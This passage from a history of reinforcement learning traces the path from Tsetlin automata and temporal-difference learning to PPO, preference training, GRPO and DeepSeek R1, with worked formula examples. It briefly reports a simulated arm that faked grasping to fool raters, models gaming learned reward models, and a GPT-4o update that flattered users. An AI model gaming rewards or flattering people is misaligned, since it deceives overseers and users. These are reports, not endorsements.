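Mikhail Tsetlin rigorously analysed a simpler problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions that each succeed with an unknown probability. A Tsetlin automaton has a row of states for each action. A success moves it deeper into the current row, and a failure moves it back towards the other. With three states per row, an automaton in the deepest state switches actions after three failures in a row. Longer rows bring it as close as desired to always choosing the better action, provided that action succeeds at least half the time.

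Tsetlin published an early account of this work from the Steklov Institute in Moscow, *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (1961), and an English translation followed in 1962. His longer survey, *Finite automata and models of simple forms of behaviour* (1963), also appeared in a journal with an English edition. By 1965 King-Sun Fu and colleagues in the United States were using automata with random choices in control engineering, an imitation lag of about four years at the height of the Cold War. By 1974 there was enough work in the field for Narendra and Thathachar to survey it in *Learning Automata*.

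Levin (2015), in *М.Л. Цетлин и развитие математического моделирования в СССР* ("M. L. Tsetlin and the development of mathematical modelling in the USSR"), describes Tsetlin's interrupted career. Tsetlin served in the war and graduated in December 1952, during an antisemitic campaign against "rootless cosmopolitans". The only job his friends and supervisor could find him was as an inspector in a radio equipment factory. From 1961 he worked mainly on the behaviour of automata, and he died in 1966, aged 41, without having written a book on the subject. Levin met Tsetlin and clearly admired him, but these facts are matters of record.

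Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* shows that Tsetlin's ideas contributed to theories of how to control large systems through local coordination, which fit poorly with a centrally planned state. The official AI programme of the 1970s and 1980s concentrated on managing complex organisations and avoided statistical learning. By the mid-1970s, leading Soviet specialists judged their theory comparable to American work but saw that they were behind in funding, training and equipment. One of them estimated in 1986 that the Soviet Union had 250 people in the field, while the United States probably had several thousand.

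Ideology is a weaker explanation than it might seem. The CIA, drawing on Soviet literature up to May 1964, judged that Marxist doctrine was not holding back this research. Kirtchik studied the official programme, so her findings don't directly explain what happened to learning automata. Tsetlin's problem also differed technically from those of the later field. His basic automaton faces the same situation repeatedly and gets feedback immediately, while a game player meets many situations and may wait a long time for a reward. The Soviet work still reached Barto and Sutton through the engineering literature and influenced their research on trial and error.

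### Temporal-difference learning in Massachusetts

In the late 1970s the US Air Force wanted an assessment of an unusual hypothesis from one of its scientists, Harry Klopf, that each neuron in the brain acts to maximise its own version of pleasure. Barto joined the project at the University of Massachusetts as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton followed as a graduate student. They concluded that AI researchers had mostly neglected real trial-and-error learning and that Klopf's ideas were worth pursuing.

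Their central method, temporal-difference learning, updates a prediction using a later prediction. After each step, the learner changes its estimate of the previous state's value:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The step size α sets how far to move towards the new estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 0.5, the reward is 0, the next state has a value of 0.8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The difference is 0.22, and a tenth of that is 0.022, so the estimate rises to 0.522.

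The learner can make this correction before the game ends, and needs no description of the rules or of its opponent. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads back from the estimates for the last moves to those for the first. Bellman's equation relates the values of neighbouring states in the same way, but temporal-difference learning estimates those values from experience.

Ian Witten has the better claim to stating the rule above first, and Barto and Sutton to making it a method that other people used. Samuel's checkers program already moved earlier scores towards later ones, but Witten, who took his doctorate at the University of Essex in England, seems to have been the first to publish the rule, in 1977. Barto and Sutton came across his paper in 1981, when they were already finishing their own system. In 1988 Sutton presented temporal-difference learning as a general method of prediction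 and proved that it converges in some cases.

The system they were finishing in 1981 had two parts. An "actor" chose actions by trial and error, and a "critic" predicted future rewards and used its prediction errors to train the actor. With Charles Anderson, another of Barto's students, they tested it on Michie's pole-balancing task. Many later systems, including some that train language models, have the same structure.

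### Q-learning and policy gradients

Values of states help only if the learner can tell which state each action will lead to. Chris Watkins removed that requirement in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. His method, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

If the current estimate for an action is 0.5 and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.8, the result, with the other numbers as before, is again 0.522. The update uses 0.8 even if the learner then tries a worse action to see what happens, so the learner can learn the best policy while still experimenting. Watkins also connected the method to Bellman's mathematics. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning to control engineers as a computationally simple way to control a system whose behaviour they don't know in advance.

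Ronald Williams of Northeastern University in Boston, the third author of that paper, developed a method that can work without value estimates. His policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. For example, a policy might have one adjustable number, θ, and pick action A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ is 0, that probability is 0.5. If the policy picks A and receives a reward of 1, Williams's rule changes θ by the step size, say 0.4, times the reward, times the rate at which the logarithm of A's probability changes with θ, which is 0.5 here. This raises θ to 0.2 and the probability of A to about 0.55.

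Rewards vary by chance, so this method is noisy and usually takes many attempts, though subtracting an average reward reduces the noise. The method's main advantage is that it works on any network that gives probabilities for its actions, including language models. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself.

### Who paid for the unfashionable decades

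Barto writes that reinforcement learning stayed on the margin of AI until fairly recently, so it matters who funded it. The Air Force paid for Bellman's work at RAND and, a generation later, for the project that brought Barto and Sutton together. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of university science, then supported Barto for decades. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* lists grants from programmes in robotics, neuroscience and cognitive science as well as AI. The agency was making a case for its own budget, but the list does show that Barto could get grants from programmes in several fields when one was out of fashion.

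Companies paid for much of the rest. By 1991 Sutton was at the laboratories of GTE, a telephone company, and from 1998 to 2002 he worked for AT&T. IBM employed Samuel and later Gerald Tesauro, whose TD-Gammon of 1992 was the field's most convincing early success. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many to store in a table, so Tesauro trained a neural network to estimate their values, using temporal-difference learning on games it played against itself. TD-Gammon played far better than any earlier program and eventually reached the level of the best human players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* quotes Tesauro calling games convenient test cases because they are closed problems.

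In 2003 Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in Edmonton, where the province paid for his chair. Alberta had no large technology company, but it already had a strong group working on computer games. One of Sutton's doctoral students there, David Silver, went on to lead the AlphaGo project in London. With a few good appointments and steady money, a small place sustained original research in an unpopular subject, though most of the commercial benefit went elsewhere.

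ACM credits Barto and Sutton with the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations" of reinforcement learning and calls temporal-difference learning their foremost contribution. It also lists policy-gradient methods, the use of neural networks to represent what a system has learned, and designs that combine learning with planning. It praises their 1998 textbook, which has more than 75,000 citations, nearly as highly. In the announcement, ACM mentions Turing and Samuel as predecessors but not Bellman, Michie, Tsetlin, Witten or Watkins. Prizes tend to simplify history in this way, so a country that counted only prizewinners would miss much of the field's origins.

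### Atari and Go in London

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Suleyman are British. Legg is a New Zealander who earned his doctorate at the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber worked. American investors provided much of the company's early money, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

Just before the sale, DeepMind had combined Q-learning with a convolutional network. The network took the last four images from an Atari video game and estimated the value of each joystick action. Neighbouring frames are so alike that training on them in order is unstable, so the system stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them. Long-Ji Lin had proposed this technique, experience replay, at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. The first paper, from December 2013, covered seven games. A later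 version of the system, published in *Nature* in 2015, played 49 games with the same settings and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

AlphaGo also combined older ideas. DeepMind first trained a network to predict human moves from about 30 million positions. It then improved the network with Williams's policy-gradient rule in games against earlier versions of itself, and the improved network beat the original more than 80% of the time. A second network estimated the chance of winning from each position. AlphaGo used both networks to guide its search through possible moves, which was based on a method that researchers in France and Hungary had developed in 2006. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by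 four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned without human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil.

DeepMind's researchers made these advances in Britain, but an American company owned the results and supplied the computing power. DeepMind also opened a laboratory in Edmonton, Canada, in 2017, with Sutton among its leaders, and closed it in 2023. The research stayed public throughout, but Alberta had no control over how long the jobs lasted.

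### Proximal policy optimisation

Policy-gradient training can ruin a policy in one step. If an update changes it too much, the next batch of experience comes from a bad policy, and the system may not recover. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley kept updates small with a method that required fairly heavy mathematics. Two years later Schulman and four colleagues at OpenAI published a simpler one, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO, as it is usually known, maximises the average of:

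min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The ratio ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.20 and an advantage of 1. Raising the probability to 0.24 makes both the ratio and the objective 1.2. Raising it to 0.30 makes the ratio 1.5, but the clipped objective stays at 1.2, so the further increase gains nothing. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability below 0.16 gains nothing more. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If the probability of an action with an advantage of −1 has risen to 0.30, the objective is −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, so the unclipped gradient still pushes the probability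 back down.

Schulman's team tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result. PPO with clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while the same training without any limit scored −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. PPO became popular largely because it was reliable and easy to program.

### Learning from human preferences

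Atari games and Go come with a score, but tasks such as writing a good summary or a helpful answer don't. In work published from 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin had a person watch a program and signal approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the actions it expected the person to approve of. In 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France instead asked people to compare whole demonstrations of a behaviour, which is usually easier than giving each one a score.

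Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind extended the French approach to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A "reward model" learned to give each clip a total score R that would predict their choices:

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the first clip about 73% of the time. When people choose otherwise, training adjusts the scores. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning system learns to earn higher scores from the reward model, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

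With 700 human comparisons, the method performed nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The team also found a weakness that persists today. One simulated arm learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

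OpenAI moved the method to language models in 2019, first for style and then for summaries. Long Ouyang and colleagues described the version that led to ChatGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), usually known as the InstructGPT paper. About 40 contractors did the human part of the work, in three stages:

1. They wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
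2. They ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts.
3. OpenAI used PPO to train the language model to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first stage. This took about 31,000 prompts and no further human ratings.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. Preference training therefore required little extra computation for anyone who already had a capable language model, though few organisations had one in 2022. The results reflect the tastes of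 a small group, whose members agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

Developers have since changed almost every stage. In December 2022, Anthropic showed that a language model guided by written principles could do much of the comparing. In 2023, a group at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference point. Within about a year, Meta had used the method to train Llama 3 and Alibaba had used it to train Qwen2, which were among the leading American and Chinese models.

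Training models to win human approval has also proved risky. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly replace the reward model with verifiable rewards, and many replace PPO with DeepSeek's GRPO, which needs no separate network to estimate values.

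## The origins of reasoning-model training in the published record

An automatic check of final answers can train a model only if the model sometimes gets an answer right. Language models answer correctly far more often when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Published attempts to train models to write these steps date back at least to work in London in 2017, seven years before OpenAI's o1.

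### Writing out the steps

For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra questions, each with a written rationale. They wanted a program that could solve such problems and explain its solutions, so they trained a recurrent network to produce the rationale together with the small calculations behind it. The network chose the right answer from five options 36% of the time. An ordinary translation-style network scored 21%, barely better than guessing.

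In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues at Google trained Transformers to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation may not fit into the step that produces the answer. Writing "9 + 7 = 16, carry 1" while adding 29 and 57 gives the model more computation and lets it read the carried digit later. When evaluating polynomials, a model trained with scratchpads got 51% right, compared with 32% for one trained to answer directly.

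In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a large enough model can reason step by step without extra training. They put eight worked examples before each question, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. With these examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 57% of a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 18% when the examples showed only the answers. The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Few organisations had a model that large, so few could have made the discovery.

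Outsiders could still build on it by renting a model. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo, working with a Google researcher, took a model that OpenAI offered online and added "Let's think step by step" to each question. Its score on the same word problems rose from 10% to 41%. On the day OpenAI announced o1, Willison described it in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialised extension of this trick.

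### Learning from correct answers

In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems, along with a method for solving more of them. One model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, chose the most promising one. They trained the verifier on solutions labelled correct if the final answer was right, so nobody had to read the working. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

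Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google used the same kind of check to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their method, STaR (2022), repeats a short loop:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question, and the system keeps the reasoning that led to right answers.
2. For each question it missed, the model sees the right answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.
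3. The researchers train the original model on everything they kept, then start again with the improved model.

A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60% for the same model trained to answer directly. Zelikman's team pointed out that throwing away the wrong answers approximates a policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Much of what later became reasoning-model training was therefore in print, on a small scale, by March 2022.

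A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding final answers with rewarding individual steps. Both methods led to about the same number of wrong answers, but feedback on the steps made the reasoning sounder. Among solutions with a right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the best earlier system. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then collected 800,000 human judgements of single steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A verifier trained on these judgements picked a correct solution for 78% of competition problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

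Human judgements of the steps in a solution are expensive and often wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 20% of OpenAI's are mistaken. Researchers at Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere had already found a way to score steps without human judgements. Their method, *Math-Shepherd* (2023), has a model finish a solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If three of four do, the step scores 0.75.

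### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with many results but few details of its methods. The company disclosed that it had used a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm to teach the model to use its chain of thought. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think about each question. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. A vote among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

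OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the reward, the training problems and the amount of computation. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for hiding the full version. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works only if nobody has trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. It did publish the full chains of thought for several problems, in which the model identified mistakes and changed its approach.

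The most useful disclosure for competitors was probably that the method worked and kept improving with more computation. Researchers elsewhere had several plausible ways to improve reasoning, and now had good reason to devote computing power to this one.

### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek had published its own training algorithm seven months earlier. PPO, the standard choice for language models, needs a second network to predict the reward, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. Prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it has written so far. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

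Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards vary. Suppose a model gives four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. PPO's clipping limits the size of the change, and a separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version.

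If two of the four answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model solves only some of the time.

GRPO's main idea was not new. Williams's policy-gradient method already allowed for subtracting an average reward, and in 2019 Wouter Kool and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam took that average from other attempts at the same problem. Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere recommended a similar method for language models in the same month that DeepSeek published GRPO. DeepSeek added scaling by standard deviation and PPO's clipping, and showed that the combination worked for mathematics.

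Shao and colleagues tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions and 64 answers to each. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. A learned reward model still scored the answers. DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore helped mostly by saving memory and tuning effort, which matters a good deal to a company with limited hardware.

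Three of the paper's lead authors were interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities. *DeepSeek-R1* credits their colleague Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and with introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics at DeepSeek.

### Verifiable rewards and the first open recipes

The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), a paper by Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington. They replaced the reward model with a program that checked whether an answer was right or met a requirement such as a word limit. They used PPO, starting from Meta's open Llama models. The gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 84% to 88% on GSM8K and from 42% to 44% on MATH.

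DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, with much the same reward, but used a far larger model and trained it for far longer. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had finished pre-training but had not been trained to follow instructions. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because the model had learned to get high scores from them without solving the problem.

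Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, in the paper's revised figures. Without being shown how to reason, it began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became more common at one point in training. Its reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.

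DeepSeek built R1 itself in four stages to fix this. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then used GRPO with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it trained on about 800,000 examples, made up of the model's best answers and some material unrelated to reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

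R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, while DeepSeek's paper listed OpenAI's o1 at 79.2%. The two 2024 AIME exams had 30 problems in total, so the gap is less than a fifth of one problem. The reasoning stages cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Anyone could now copy these cheaper stages, but they still needed a strong base model to apply them to.

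Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot judged each answer against the average for its group and did not use a second network. It extended training to texts of 128,000 tokens and penalised needlessly long answers. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, which discusses the two Chinese models together, credits o1 with pioneering the approach.

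### The 130 days from o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. This is one of the clearest examples of an imitation lag in AI, but other start and end points give quite different lags.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6% |
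| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 73.3% (January 2025 version) |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |

The developers reported these scores themselves at the time, and later models solve nearly every AIME problem. DeepSeek passed o1-preview's score 69 days after its release and caught up with the full o1 in 46 days. Google had more computing power and had published much of the earlier research, but its first reasoning model came out about a month after DeepSeek's. A country's access to talent or chips therefore doesn't explain the order in which these models appeared very well.

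The interval appears longer when counted from OpenAI's internal work. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the company had a project called Q*, later renamed Strawberry, that could solve grade-school mathematics. If that was an early form of o1, OpenAI had a lead of at least 14 months, and kept most of it by not disclosing the work. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) opens with an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead at "closer to three months" rather than 18. The executive may have been counting from public releases.

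DeepSeek could have discovered the method independently, and part of it was certainly DeepSeek's own work. GRPO predates o1, and in the 2024 paper DeepSeek had already compared learned rewards with a simple check of the answer. But R1's long chains of thought came after OpenAI had shown that they worked, and in the first version of its paper DeepSeek credited o1 with introducing them.

The evidence better fits the view that DeepSeek reconstructed OpenAI's method from public information. Every ingredient of R1-Zero had been published by early 2024, and OpenAI's announcement indicated how to combine them. DeepSeek also reported that two approaches had failed: rewarding individual steps and using a search like AlphaGo's to explore possible solutions. A company with inside knowledge of OpenAI's method would have had less reason to spend time on those. Moonshot reached similar conclusions at the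 same time, which also suggests that the method was fairly easy to find once people knew it existed.

American researchers then drew on DeepSeek's work. Within days of R1's release, a team at Berkeley reproduced its reasoning behaviour in a small model that played a number game, for about $30. In February 2025 Meta and university researchers published SWE-RL, which used DeepSeek's GRPO method to train a model to fix software. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41.0% of a standard set of real programming problems. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been influenced by R1.

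### OpenAI's allegation of copying

OpenAI has a different explanation for DeepSeek's speed. Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In a letter to the House committee, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning, as CyberScoop reported in *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to grade answers, according to Claims Journal (2025). The committee called unlawful distillation "highly likely".

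In a further memo to Congress in February 2026, OpenAI described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that reached American models through intermediaries to hide their origin (Taipei Times, 2026). The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Just Security reports. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. These later accusations are about ongoing conduct, so they can't show how DeepSeek made R1.

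DeepSeek denied to the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* says the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from those answers indirectly.

That concession weakens one of the committee's arguments. Calcalist reported that the committee cited "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" in R1 that resembled OpenAI's, but a model could pick up such phrases from the web. Yusuf Mahmood pointed out in testimony to the committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve R1. Practically every language model uses external data, and its use in R1 doesn't identify OpenAI as the source.

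R1-Zero is the best evidence in DeepSeek's favour, because it reached 77.9% on the AIME without training on examples of reasoning. Training on a few thousand such examples brought the base model to 59.0%, so it matters a great deal where they came from. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the *Nature* reviewers, couldn't rule out copying, but said other laboratories' replications showed that the method probably works without it.

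Copying works well when the teacher model's full reasoning is available. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the AIME when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could have copied o1 this way only by getting past OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI alleges that it did, but has published too little evidence for outsiders to judge.

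DeepSeek's denial covers reasoning examples, but not the use of OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires its data. It is therefore quite possible that OpenAI's outputs helped, especially with the base model, but they aren't needed to explain how R1 learned to reason.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

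If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, a country that imports base models imports most of the reasoning as well. Researchers test whether it does by comparing the success rates of the base and trained models with one attempt per problem and with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

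In 2024, Shao and colleagues found that GRPO made their model's most common answer more accurate but did not increase the number of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts. They concluded that training had helped the model choose among answers it could already produce. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found the same pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts.

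A group led by Microsoft researchers in Beijing replied in June 2025 that allowing a model many attempts rewards lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 tries. When the group counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead.

Nvidia researchers argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier reinforcement learning runs had been too short to teach models to solve problems their base models could not. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that its base model never solved, however many attempts it made. It improved least on tasks where the base model was already strong, such as mathematics.

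The choice of base model also affects the results. A group at the University of Washington rewarded one of Alibaba's Qwen models at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its MATH score still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when only correct answers were rewarded. Llama models showed no such gain. Many 2025 papers used only Qwen, so some of their improvements probably came from behavior Qwen had already learned.

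*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) partly reconciles these results. Its experiments used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen before. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do and pre-training had included at least a little relevant material. It added little on problems that were too easy or completely unfamiliar.

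DeepSeek gives a similar explanation in the January 2026 revision of its paper, attributing part of R1's success to a base model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning and could generate plausible solutions for further training to select from. Most of these experiments used small models and modest amounts of training, so they don't establish a limit on what much longer training could add. But they suggest that a laboratory without a strong base model would gain little from the training method alone.

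### Methods since R1

Most of the well-known changes to GRPO came from Asia. In March 2025 ByteDance and Tsinghua published DAPO, which skips any question whose answers are all right or all wrong. It also raises PPO's usual limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28%. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, so the model picks up unusual ideas slowly. DAPO reached 50% on the AIME with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used for its reported 47% with the same model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO with a correct answer as the only reward.

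Researchers in Singapore found a flaw in the original GRPO formula the same month. The formula divided each answer's total by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens received a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens did. Models could therefore reduce the penalty for mistakes by giving longer answers. The researchers removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, and got equally good results with shorter wrong answers.

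Alibaba's GSPO, from July 2025, measures how much the probability of a whole answer has changed instead of treating each token separately. This makes training steadier for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small update can send a token to different experts. MiniMax in Shanghai changed the clipping rule so that rare but important words still contribute to learning. In another case of an American company building on published Chinese work, Meta and several universities adopted MiniMax's rule in October 2025 for a study that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time.

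Developers have also tried to extend rewards to work that a simple program can't check. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, trains one model to grade proofs and another to write them, and checks that the grader's criticisms are real. It reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four months after OpenAI and Google did so with unpublished methods. In January 2026 Moonshot described using reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to divide a task among as many as 100 copies of itself.

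Another approach is on-policy distillation, which researchers at Google DeepMind developed in 2023. The student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. Alibaba reported in 2025 that this gave a small Qwen3 model better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the chip time. The student needs the teacher's probability for each token, which companies that sell access to closed models seldom provide in full. The method therefore suits laboratories that have a strong teacher of their own or can download one. In January 2026, a group at ETH Zurich proposed a version that needs no separate teacher. The model rereads its failed attempt together with feedback, such as an error message, and acts as its own teacher.

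As with architecture, the American companies' secrecy probably makes China's share of the published methods larger than its share of the ideas. Some of the mathematics is much older than any of these companies. Kimi k1.5's training rule is a form of mirror descent, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed in Moscow in the 1970s. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) applies related mathematics to GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. The paper cites the 1967 Soviet journal article in which Lev Bregman of Leningrad introduced the measure of distance it uses.

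## Where AI research is concentrated today: papers, models, people and computing power

China publishes more AI papers than any other country, while the United States builds more of the leading models. The two countries produce nearly equal numbers of the most-cited papers. The best-known figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and its chapter on papers and models, *Research and Development* (2026).

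| Measure | China | United States | India | US figure for every 100 in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
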